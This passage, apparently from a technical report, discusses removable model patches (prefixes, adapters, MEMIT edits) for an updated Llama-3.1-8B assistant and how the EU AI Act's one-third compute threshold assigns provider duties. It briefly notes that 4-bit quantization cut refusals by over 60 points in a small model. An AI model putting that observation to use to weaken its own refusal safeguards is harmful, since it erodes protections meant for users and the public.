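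Removable patches need the same tests as permanent ones. A prefix trained against gender bias lowered the toxic rate from 100% to 0%, but text quality fell sharply, so Arif and colleagues don't count this as a real improvement. Removing a patch can also cause problems for other patches. If an engineer trained a second prefix with the first in place, removing the first leaves the second in a setting where nobody has trained or tested it. Similarly, an adapter trained for one set of weights may fail after a rebuild changes those weights.

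The company could also keep its MEMIT edits removable. MEMIT's change to a weight matrix is a product of smaller matrices, one of which has only one column per corrected fact. For 50 facts, two thin matrices with (4,096 + 14,336) × 50 = 921,600 numbers can hold the change to one layer. Five layers need about 4.6 million numbers, or 9 megabytes at 16 bits. An engineer could calculate the edits from the rounded weights and add them while the model runs, so a second rounding would not alter them. This approach is inferred from the formula, and Kolbeinsson and colleagues did not test it. Lakra and Feng stored edits in a separate matrix on a 4-bit model, and those edits often failed when the question was reworded.

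Removable patches suit an assistant that runs only on the company's servers, where customers can't switch the patches off. If the company puts the model on customers' phones, it has to remove hazardous knowledge from the weights themselves.

### When an update creates duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, normally the organization that develops it and puts it on the market. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a model that its original provider develops further, for example by quantizing it, counts as the same model. The provider must keep the technical documentation up to date and, for the most capable models, continue to assess and reduce *systemic risk*, the risk of large-scale harm from their advanced capabilities.

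Different rules apply when another company changes the model. That company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk.

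The computing used to update the customer assistant is far below these limits. Training Llama-3.1-8B took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the one-third threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. Continued pretraining on 6 billion tokens takes 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations, so it would take more than 800 such runs to reach the threshold and about 115 to reach the lower fallback limit of 3.3 × 10²². Fifty edits, a short unlearning run and compression use very little computing by comparison.

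A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its modification and the new training data. It also needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the data it used. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to as well, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the additional safety duties.

The computing used for a small update is a poor guide to its effect. Rounding a model to 4 bits takes little computing but has cut refusals by more than 60 percentage points in a small model. The guidelines leave some room for such cases because they treat the threshold as indicative and a significant change as the condition. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is more categorical and states that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed the one-third threshold. It adds that the guidelines are not legally binding, each case needs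 its own assessment, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's power to enforce these duties with fines began on 2 August 2026.

A company that stays below the threshold still has other obligations. It may count as the provider of the AI system it built around the model, and providers of AI systems have separate duties under the Act. The guidelines also don't cover other EU laws, so a customer can still complain about false personal data under the GDPR, and a copyright owner can still sue over song lyrics.
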